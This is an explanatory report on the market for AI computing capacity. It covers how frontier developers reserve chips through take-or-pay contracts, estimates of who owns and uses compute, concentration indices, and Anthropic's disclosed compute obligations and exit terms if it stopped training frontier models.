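# Reserved computing capacity for AI: who holds it, who depends on it, and who could take it over if a developer withdrew

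## How AI computing capacity is bought and reserved

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. Both need chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, all of which are scarce. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, therefore arranges its supply years ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the November 2026 version of its stock-market filing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

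Commitments on this scale tie developers, suppliers and the suppliers' lenders to one another, and leave fewer chips for other buyers. If a developer stopped training frontier models, many smaller buyers might take over its chips, or perhaps only its direct rivals could. That would depend largely on the terms on which the developer holds the capacity and on how much of it has been built.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit doesn't measure memory, networking or software, all of which matter when one user wants another's chips.

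### From chip order to working cluster

Several companies help supply any large block of compute. The chip maker, most often Nvidia, designs the chips and pays a manufacturer, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to produce them. A data centre builder constructs the building and brings in power. A cloud company fills the building with servers and rents them to the developer, and lenders provide much of the money before the developer pays any rent. The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

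These roles overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out compute and trains its own models. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

Buying a block of compute starts with an order for chips. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for tens of thousands of chips at roughly half a year if the chip factories have spare capacity. If they don't, a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years, partly because the manufacturing equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new factory takes four to five years.

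Building a data centre usually takes longer than getting the chips. The same analysis gives one to two years for a data centre that costs a few billion dollars and two to three for a very large one, though the AI developer xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. At the sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projected dates. A gigawatt is about what the city of Seattle uses on average. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is this size, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that it costs $32 billion and takes around two years to build.

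After a data center's roof is finished, crews still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this work by default when it estimates opening dates from satellite images, and longer if the cooling or power is missing. Power can be the slowest part. In an industry survey from mid-2025, the average wait for a large power transformer was about 128 weeks. Builders avoid this wait where they can. The plan at Abilene was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later.

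Many of these steps run in parallel, but together they still take years, so suppliers sell a good deal of capacity before it is running. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, reported that CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract in autumn 2026 and a little over 1.7 gigawatts running. A developer that gave up its reservations would give up some working chips and some claims on future capacity. Those claims would not help a new user who needs chips this month.

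### Ways of obtaining compute

A company that needs compute can buy the hardware or rent it, and rental contracts last from one hour to five years or more.

| Arrangement | Usual term | What the buyer pays | What the buyer can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Working life of the chips | Everything up front: chips, building, power | Full control, along with the risk of idle or outdated chips |
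| Multi-year reservation | Several years | A minimum sum, whether or not it uses the chips | An agreed amount of capacity, once the supplier delivers it |
| Short reservation | Days or weeks | The whole fee at booking | A fixed number of chips between fixed dates |
| Hourly rental (on demand) | None | The highest hourly price, for hours run only | No claim on chips it has not yet started using |
| Spot rental | None | A lower price for spare capacity | Very little: the provider can take the chips back at short notice |

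Owning computing capacity requires the most money. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus alone cost nearly $10 billion. Before SpaceX acquired xAI, it was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its compute.

Multi-year reservations are standard for the other frontier developers. CoreWeave's committed contracts average about five years, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The stated length can overstate the commitment, though. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to a three-year contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either company may end it on 90 days' notice.

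Short reservations have public prices. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells them as "Capacity Blocks". In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an H100 at $5.19 an hour in its US regions and a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, at $12.36. The H100 price had been $3.93 in March 2025. Buyers lock in the price on the day they book, which protects them from increases until the reservation ends. Under the terms in AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book up to eight weeks ahead, cannot cancel, and loses the machines at a set time on the last day.

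AWS also limits each customer organisation to 256 of these machines on any date, or 2,048 H100s at eight per machine. Two weeks at that limit would cost about $3.6 million at the August price. This is a lot of compute for a start-up or a university but little for a frontier developer. xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on about 100,000 H100e. The organisations that depend on short reservations are mostly of a different kind from those that depend on multi-year ones.

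Hourly rental suits intermittent work, provided that chips are available when needed. Spot rental suits jobs that can save their progress, stop, and resume later. Neither gives a developer enough certainty to plan a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips for months.

### Take-or-pay

Most multi-year reservations are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum even if it leaves the capacity unused. Suppose a buyer reserves 1,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the bill is about $26.3 million. If the buyer runs the chips only 60% of the time, the bill stays the same, so each chip-hour used costs $5 instead of $3. In general, the cost per chip-hour used is the contract price divided by the share of reserved hours used.

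GMI Cloud, which itself rents out chips, recommends that buyers work out their break-even point before they reserve anything. If hourly rental costs $4, the $3 reservation is cheaper only for a buyer that will use more than 75% of the reserved capacity. A buyer that used 60% would have paid about $21.0 million for hourly rental, about $5 million less than the reservation cost.

Once the contract is signed, the buyer owes the $26.3 million whether or not it uses the capacity, so any income from the idle hours is better than none. If it can sublet the unused 40% at $2 an hour, it recovers about $7.0 million, and its cost per hour used drops from $5.00 to $3.67. A developer that stopped training would have a far larger share of its capacity idle, and so would have good reason to accept a price well below what it pays. Whether it could sublet depends on the contract, which may forbid subletting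 or may let the supplier take the capacity back and rent it to someone else.

### Why both sides sign for years

Developers reserve computing capacity because it is scarce. Without a reservation, a developer has to take whatever is left at the current price. Anthropic did this in 2026 when demand exceeded its supply. Its operating result fell from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. A long contract avoids that cost but creates another risk. Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers while its own customers are free to leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

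Suppliers want customers to commit in advance because they can borrow against the promised payments. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports how CoreWeave's finance chief described the process. The company first funds a cluster with debt, customer prepayments and its own capital. Contracted revenue begins when it delivers the cluster and pays down the debt on the equipment, after which the company keeps what comes in. The customer's contract thus serves much the same purpose as collateral. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that CoreWeave, with about $46.9 billion of debt, was planning a loan tied to customer contracts at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, roughly half the yield on its junk bonds.

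Some customers pay for computing capacity in advance. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in prepayments in the third quarter of 2026 and expected about $9 billion more over the following three months. A customer that prepays is in effect lending to its supplier and is repaid only in compute.

Suppliers publish their backlog, the revenue they have under contract but have not yet earned, which company filings report as "remaining performance obligations". CoreWeave also uses a wider measure of its own, which adds other amounts it expects from committed contracts. At the end of 2025, the narrower figure was $60.7 billion and the wider one $66.8 billion. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) made its figure subject to delivery and availability of the service, so a late building or a missing transformer would delay the revenue.

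While chips are scarce, a supplier can charge a higher rate for a contract of a few months than for one of five years. CoreWeave's managers attributed part of the improvement in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 to short-term contracts. A supplier with no debt might prefer these contracts, but one that has to finance its next building probably cannot rely on them, because lenders want to see who will be paying in four years.

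### Dependency, withdrawal and absorption

Dependency risk here is the harm one party suffers when another fails to deliver, stops paying or keeps the chips for itself. It runs in three directions.

If a supplier opens a data centre late, the developer's training run is delayed, and the developer cannot easily find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere. Suppliers also depend on other companies. CoreWeave, for example, warns investors that it relies on a limited number of equipment makers, on outside data centre providers and on utilities for power.

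Suppliers depend on developers because a few customers account for most of the suppliers' promised revenue. At the start of 2025, a single customer made up 85% of CoreWeave's backlog. By the end of the year, no customer made up more than 35%, which still leaves the company badly exposed to losing its biggest customer.

Cloud customers depend on how a hyperscaler divides its chips when it doesn't have enough for everyone. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how Microsoft gave new chips to its own products and researchers first, because it valued those uses more, and left the remainder for its cloud customers. Microsoft's finance chief said that growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the chips that came online over two quarters.

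Withdrawal means a developer's decision to stop training frontier models, whether or not it keeps serving its existing ones. The company need not close. If the developer keeps selling access to its existing models, it still needs chips for inference, earns revenue and owes its suppliers, and it frees at most the capacity it used for training and research. It might free none, because it could use its training chips for inference instead. CoreWeave and others build data centres that can serve either purpose, within the technical limits of each chip.

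If the company closes, it stops using all of its capacity at once and stops making the payments that suppliers rely on to repay their loans. A closure would hurt suppliers and lenders immediately, whereas a withdrawal would first hurt the developer's own finances. Over time, a withdrawal can lead to a closure, because a developer that no longer improves its models may lose customers to rivals that do, and then lack the income to meet contracts it signed when it expected to grow.

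When a developer gives up computing capacity, other users may take it over, a process called absorption. It can be measured by how much capacity they take, how quickly, at what price and for what work. Absorption depends on substitutability, which is how readily one user or block of compute can replace another at similar cost and speed. A rival developer might take an entire cluster within a month, at nearly the old price, and train its next model on it. Alternatively, several hundred small firms might fill the same cluster over a year, at half the price, with inference and modest training jobs. All the chips are used in both cases, but the withdrawal reduces the compute that goes into frontier training only in the second.

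## Who owns the world's AI compute and who uses it

A handful of technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, but many more organisations use them. Contracts for future capacity are even more concentrated, with OpenAI and Anthropic having signed nearly nine-tenths of them by value. If either developer withdrew, the chips it used would have a new user but the same owners, so how use is divided matters most in judging who could take over the capacity.

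### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting chips smuggled in past US export controls.

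In an earlier post, Epoch AI estimated that the hyperscalers owned about two thirds of the world's AI compute. The difference probably comes from an error listed in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Until April 2026, Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category for all other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. If the five companies owned 14.2 million H100e, their share would be 68% of a world total of 21 million and 71% of a total of 20 million.

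Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so Epoch AI estimates who owns what. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides this among the companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending, as its *Methodology* explains. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. It also assigns all Google-designed chips to Google and all Amazon-designed chips to Amazon, which is a large part of why the hyperscalers' share of all compute is so much higher than their share of Nvidia's sales.

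These estimates can change substantially. When Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, Epoch AI cut its own figure from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales. The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

Neoclouds are probably the most important of those other customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity. Projects that governments outside the US support made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies seem to own most of these projects. The remaining customers include national laboratories and businesses that want control over their own hardware. Epoch AI counts the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent as belonging to the cloud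 companies.

### Chips sold and chips running

These ownership figures mainly cover chips sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at only 12 to 16 million.

The gap between chips sold and chips in service exists because a chip maker books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers still have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI has little direct evidence on the delay across the industry, so it estimates running capacity from earlier sales. If chips take one quarter to go into service, the capacity running at the end of 2025 was everything sold by the end of September, about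 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, it was everything sold by the end of June, about 12 million.

A few months make this much difference because sales are growing so fast. On these figures, the makers sold a fifth of the 20 million in the last three months of 2025. The delay also varies. Overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. But if some chips sit in storage for a year while others are installed almost at once, applying one typical delay to all of them underestimates running capacity.

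### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for the five US developers with the most compute, covering research, training and inference. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that each true value lies within the range shown.

| Developer | Compute in use at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
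| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if that was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Anthropic alone accounts for between 7% and 10%. Much of the remaining compute runs social media recommendation and advertising systems, models from smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download), and AI for images, biology and robotics. Many organisations outside the frontier therefore already use AI chips, although many use far fewer than a frontier developer does.

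### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported the capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers convert the 2025 figure to H100e.

1. They start from 1,900 megawatts and allow for rounding, since OpenAI gives its figures to the nearest 100 megawatts.
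2. They decide what the power figure covers. They put a 90% probability on its meaning the power for computing equipment alone. Otherwise it also includes cooling and other overheads, and they divide it by 1.1 to 1.7 to remove them.
3. They allow for errors in OpenAI's own figure, with a slight upward adjustment. After these steps the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.
4. They divide the power among chip types. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so they assume that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier.
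5. They divide the power for each type by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200.
6. They convert the chips to H100e. An H100 counts as 1 and a GB200 as 2.53.

One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100s, or 690 H100e. It supports only about 480 GB200s, but these are equivalent to 1,210 H100e. OpenAI had a mix of old and new chips, and the calculation gives an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.74 million H100e for 1,950 megawatts.

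The researchers repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the middle 90% of the results ran from 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, they also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million. This agreement supports the 2025 estimate, but the two methods are further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

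Epoch AI has weaker evidence for the other developers. Its figure for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. In the memo, Anthropic has about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported spending on compute in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Separate estimates of the Amazon data centres that serve Anthropic support a total above 1 million H100e.

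To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, the researchers start with the 5 million H100e that Google owns, estimate that 3.4 million were running, and allot 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but the researchers mostly had to guess how much of each half serves DeepMind. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess about how much of its compute goes to recommending content. The SpaceXAI figure is more certain because the company has published chip counts, though the central estimate is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the launch post.

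The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are also not quite comparable. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and tries to leave it out for OpenAI, which doesn't. Including or excluding it could change either total by 10% to 25%.

### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI has not formally forecast capacity for the end of 2026, but its partial figures show that the 2025 estimates are already out of date. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, which would take it above 5 million H100e.

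Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and one Amazon site that serves it grew by about 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would bring Anthropic's total to nearly 1.7 million. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. SpaceX's own AI developers had about 1.1 million H100e left in mid-2026, before Google was due to start renting another 280,000 from SpaceX in October.

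World supply is growing quickly too. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. He reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more compute than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

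H100e may understate how much more work the newer chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that peak speed grew 2.6 times while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. An old cluster that a developer released could therefore be worth less for inference than its H100e figure suggests.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. One company with the whole market scores 10,000, two equal companies score 5,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score.

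AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed deals for AI computing power as of November 2026.

| Buyer | Contracts ($ billion) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 730.4 | 46.5% | 2,164 |
| Anthropic | 671.5 | 42.8% | 1,829 |
| Microsoft | 70.9 | 4.5% | 20 |
| Meta | 65.2 | 4.2% | 17 |
| All others | 32.0 | 2.0% | 4 at most |

The index is about 4,030, equivalent to about two and a half buyers of equal size. OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost all of it, so the unknown split among the smallest buyers barely affects it.

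The suppliers in the same contracts are less concentrated. Oracle and Microsoft have about $300 billion each, and Amazon has $248 billion. The index would be about 1,700 if the remaining money went to as few other companies as possible, none with more than Amazon, and lower if it were spread more widely.

Ownership of chips gives a similar result. Google has about 25% of the world's compute, Meta has about 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have 36%. The index is between roughly 1,200 and 1,600 however those three divide their share, provided that no owner is larger than Google and none outside the five has more than 5%. The closest available figures for cloud companies cover data centres of every kind. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 58% of hyperscale capacity in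 2025, so the index there must be at least 1,100.

Use is the least concentrated. The five developers contribute about 330 points to the index if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or 580 if 12 million were. Other users probably don't add enough to bring the total to 1,000. If the market consisted only of the five developers, the index would be about 2,200. The market is therefore much more concentrated if only frontier developers can make good use of a large cluster than if any user of AI chips can.

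### How far to trust the contract tally

Anthropic's contracts are the easiest to check, because the company has filed for a stock-market listing. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*, a Korean news report on the October version of the filing, lists the main deals:

- at least $269.4 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft
- $161 billion with Broadcom
- up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX
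- up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda
- more than $20 billion for AMD chips

These add up to about $657 billion, within 3% of AIStockWire's figure.

Both totals are well below the $900.9 billion of obligations that Anthropic reported in November. That figure includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not yet begun, as well as commitments that Anthropic signed after September. AIStockWire lists data centre leases separately because tenants often resell leased space as cloud compute, so the same money could be counted twice. Subtracting the leases from Anthropic's figure leaves about $450 billion, which still doesn't match AIStockWire's tally. One likely reason is that AIStockWire seems to count the Broadcom deal, an equipment lease, as a compute contract. Another is that it includes the maximum value of deals that Anthropic can partly cancel.

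OpenAI's total is harder to verify because the company has no public filing of its own. AIStockWire relies on announcements and suppliers' filings, which don't disclose whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the $730.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Adding It Up* that the suppliers' filings measure such commitments on a different scale from the announcements. Other counts are higher. Tunguz, whose list includes hardware as well as cloud services, reached $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* calculated its total by multiplying more than 20 gigawatts of planned capacity by about $50 billion per gigawatt.

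The index is not very sensitive to these disagreements. It rises to about 4,500 with Tunguz's figure for OpenAI. According to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a September count by the news site The Information gave Anthropic $517 billion, which keeps the index close to 4,000. Restricting the index to contracts that AIStockWire marks as non-cancellable would raise it to 10,000, since only Anthropic has any. That result reflects who has published contract terms and is weak evidence about the market.

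A more serious limit is that the tally covers only contracts between companies, so it omits the data centres that Google and Meta own and use to supply most of their developers' compute. Microsoft's $70.9 billion may also include capacity that goes on to OpenAI and is therefore counted twice. The contracts run for different periods at different prices, so a share of the dollar total isn't a share of the chips. The index is best used to measure how far suppliers' promised sales depend on a few buyers, and is a poor guide to how many organisations could use the chips.

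### Could two developers end up with most of the compute?

Use may become much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the world total. In its example, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)^*t* after *t* years.

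This gives a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four. It passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year.

As the two developers' shares of the world's AI compute grew, it would become much harder for other users to take over the compute of one that left. If the two were the same size and each had 10%, all other users together would have 80% and could take over the departing developer's compute by expanding by an eighth. If each had 40%, the others would have only 20% and would have to triple their compute to take it all. The remaining large developer would then be the obvious buyer.

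The projection depends heavily on the growth rates. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the two developers would have only 52% of world capacity after five years. If world capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years.

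OpenAI's plans fall short of quadrupling its compute every year for five years. In April 2026 it told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, about 16 times its capacity at the end of 2025. Its power capacity would therefore grow 1.7 to 2 times a year, depending on whether the target date is the start or end of 2030. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about a third faster than its power because chips have become more efficient. If this continues, its compute would grow roughly 2.3 to 2.7 times a year, which is slower than the world total in Epoch AI's example. OpenAI could raise its target, and Anthropic has been growing faster, but the 80% figure requires both companies to keep growing faster than OpenAI currently plans to.

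Other users also control much of the compute, many through long contracts that a growing developer would need to buy out. Google and Meta earn a great deal from using AI chips in advertising and have their own models to train. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. In such a shortage, extra capacity goes to the highest bidder, and OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outbidding the others only while their revenue and investors allow it.

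Even if they succeed, they will eventually run out of other people's compute to take over, and can then grow only as fast as the industry builds. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, even with better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it took most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Epoch AI thinks it could double every year from there only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

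## Anthropic's contracts: what a developer owes if it stops using its capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed most of the contracts for future compute, but only Anthropic has published any of its terms. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must describe its main obligations in a registration statement called Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) came out on 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November, before its shares began trading on 19 November.

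If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would still owe between two-thirds and three-quarters of the money it has promised under its contracts, including most of what falls due in the first year. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep using the chips or find someone else to pay for them, unless it ran out of money or its suppliers agreed to release it.

### How much, and when

Obligations in the 10 November amendment totaled $900.9 billion, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. The yearly averages below are based on the timing of the obligations in the amendment, as reported by EconoTimes.

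| Period | Amount due ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The largest payments fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, so revenue must grow substantially to cover these payments alone.

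*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a schedule by calendar year for part of the total, taken from Anthropic's table of commitments. The table leaves out leases that have not started and deals signed after September. It shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028.

Half of the $900.9 billion is for leases that had not started by the end of September, so much of what Anthropic would give up in a withdrawal is capacity that nobody can use yet. The total for such leases rose from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

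Anthropic expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion on top of the reported total, under agreements with no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this appears to be for Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. The final sum depends on how much capacity is delivered and at what price.

### How each contract can end

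*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describe the terms of the largest cloud contracts. The table adds the main conditions of the deals with two neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale.

| Supplier | Amount and term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
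| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 | A serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, or, block by block, capacity that it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
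| Lambda | $34.9 billion of the commitment | Lambda's failure to secure the lease on its building |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | The deal depends on Nscale finding the financing |

The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the total that Anthropic reported on 2 November. Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage". Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must make a "true-up" payment if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it had spent $80 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe the remaining $41.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Sean calculates that the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year if each is spread evenly over its contract.

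Of these exits, only the notice period in the SpaceX agreements covers a change of plan by Anthropic. The company's directors could have non-financial reasons to stop training. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty does not reduce what the company owes Google.

The Microsoft contract commits Anthropic slightly less firmly than the other two. It began only in November 2026, and Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. If Anthropic withdrew early in the contract, it could cancel the blocks that Microsoft had failed to deliver, but it would still have to pay for everything that arrived.

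### Leased chips and twenty-year sites

Anthropic is also adding capacity outside the cloud companies, under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land, arrange the power, and build and run the data centres, and Anthropic installs chips that it leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company wants to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it. The first site opened in 2026.

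The largest chip leases are with Broadcom. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) values them at $161.2 billion. Forlini gives $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest, which could account for most of the difference. The leases are probably hard to leave. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, $165.5 billion more than the three cloud minimums combined. That excess is close to Rijo's value for the Broadcom leases, so the non-cancellable total may include them.

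Anthropic's commitments for buildings and power last much longer than its commitments for chips. Some of its power and site contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with take-or-pay terms and payments that rise every year. At some sites, Anthropic also pays for the gas generators' fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre company's power purchases. Global Data Center Hub points out that if a tenant stops paying, chips still have some value to the company that leases them out, whereas a gas plant built for a single group of data centres has no such fallback.

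Anthropic commits to buildings early and puts off most of its chip orders until it knows what it needs. If it withdrew between those two steps, it would be paying for a building with power and cooling but no chips. If it withdrew after a five-year chip lease had ended, it could have 15 years of site payments left. In both cases the next user would have to bring its own chips. Few small companies could do that on this scale, but an established neocloud, a hyperscaler or a rival developer might be able to.

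### The $213.8 billion that Anthropic may not have to pay

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic separated out about $213.8 billion of obligations that can be terminated or that take effect only if certain conditions are met, such as a supplier obtaining financing, a building or a permit. Radar Digital notes that this doesn't mean the whole sum can be cancelled.

Most of the conditions Anthropic has disclosed let it leave a contract if the supplier can't deliver. If the supplier does deliver, the contract can become a firm obligation without any decision by Anthropic. On the day of the share listing, Patience reported that Lambda had missed the deadline for its building lease and that Anthropic could now terminate their $34.9 billion contract. Anthropic would have lost that option if Lambda had signed in time. It could still lose a similar option with Nscale, which is looking for the money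 it needs.

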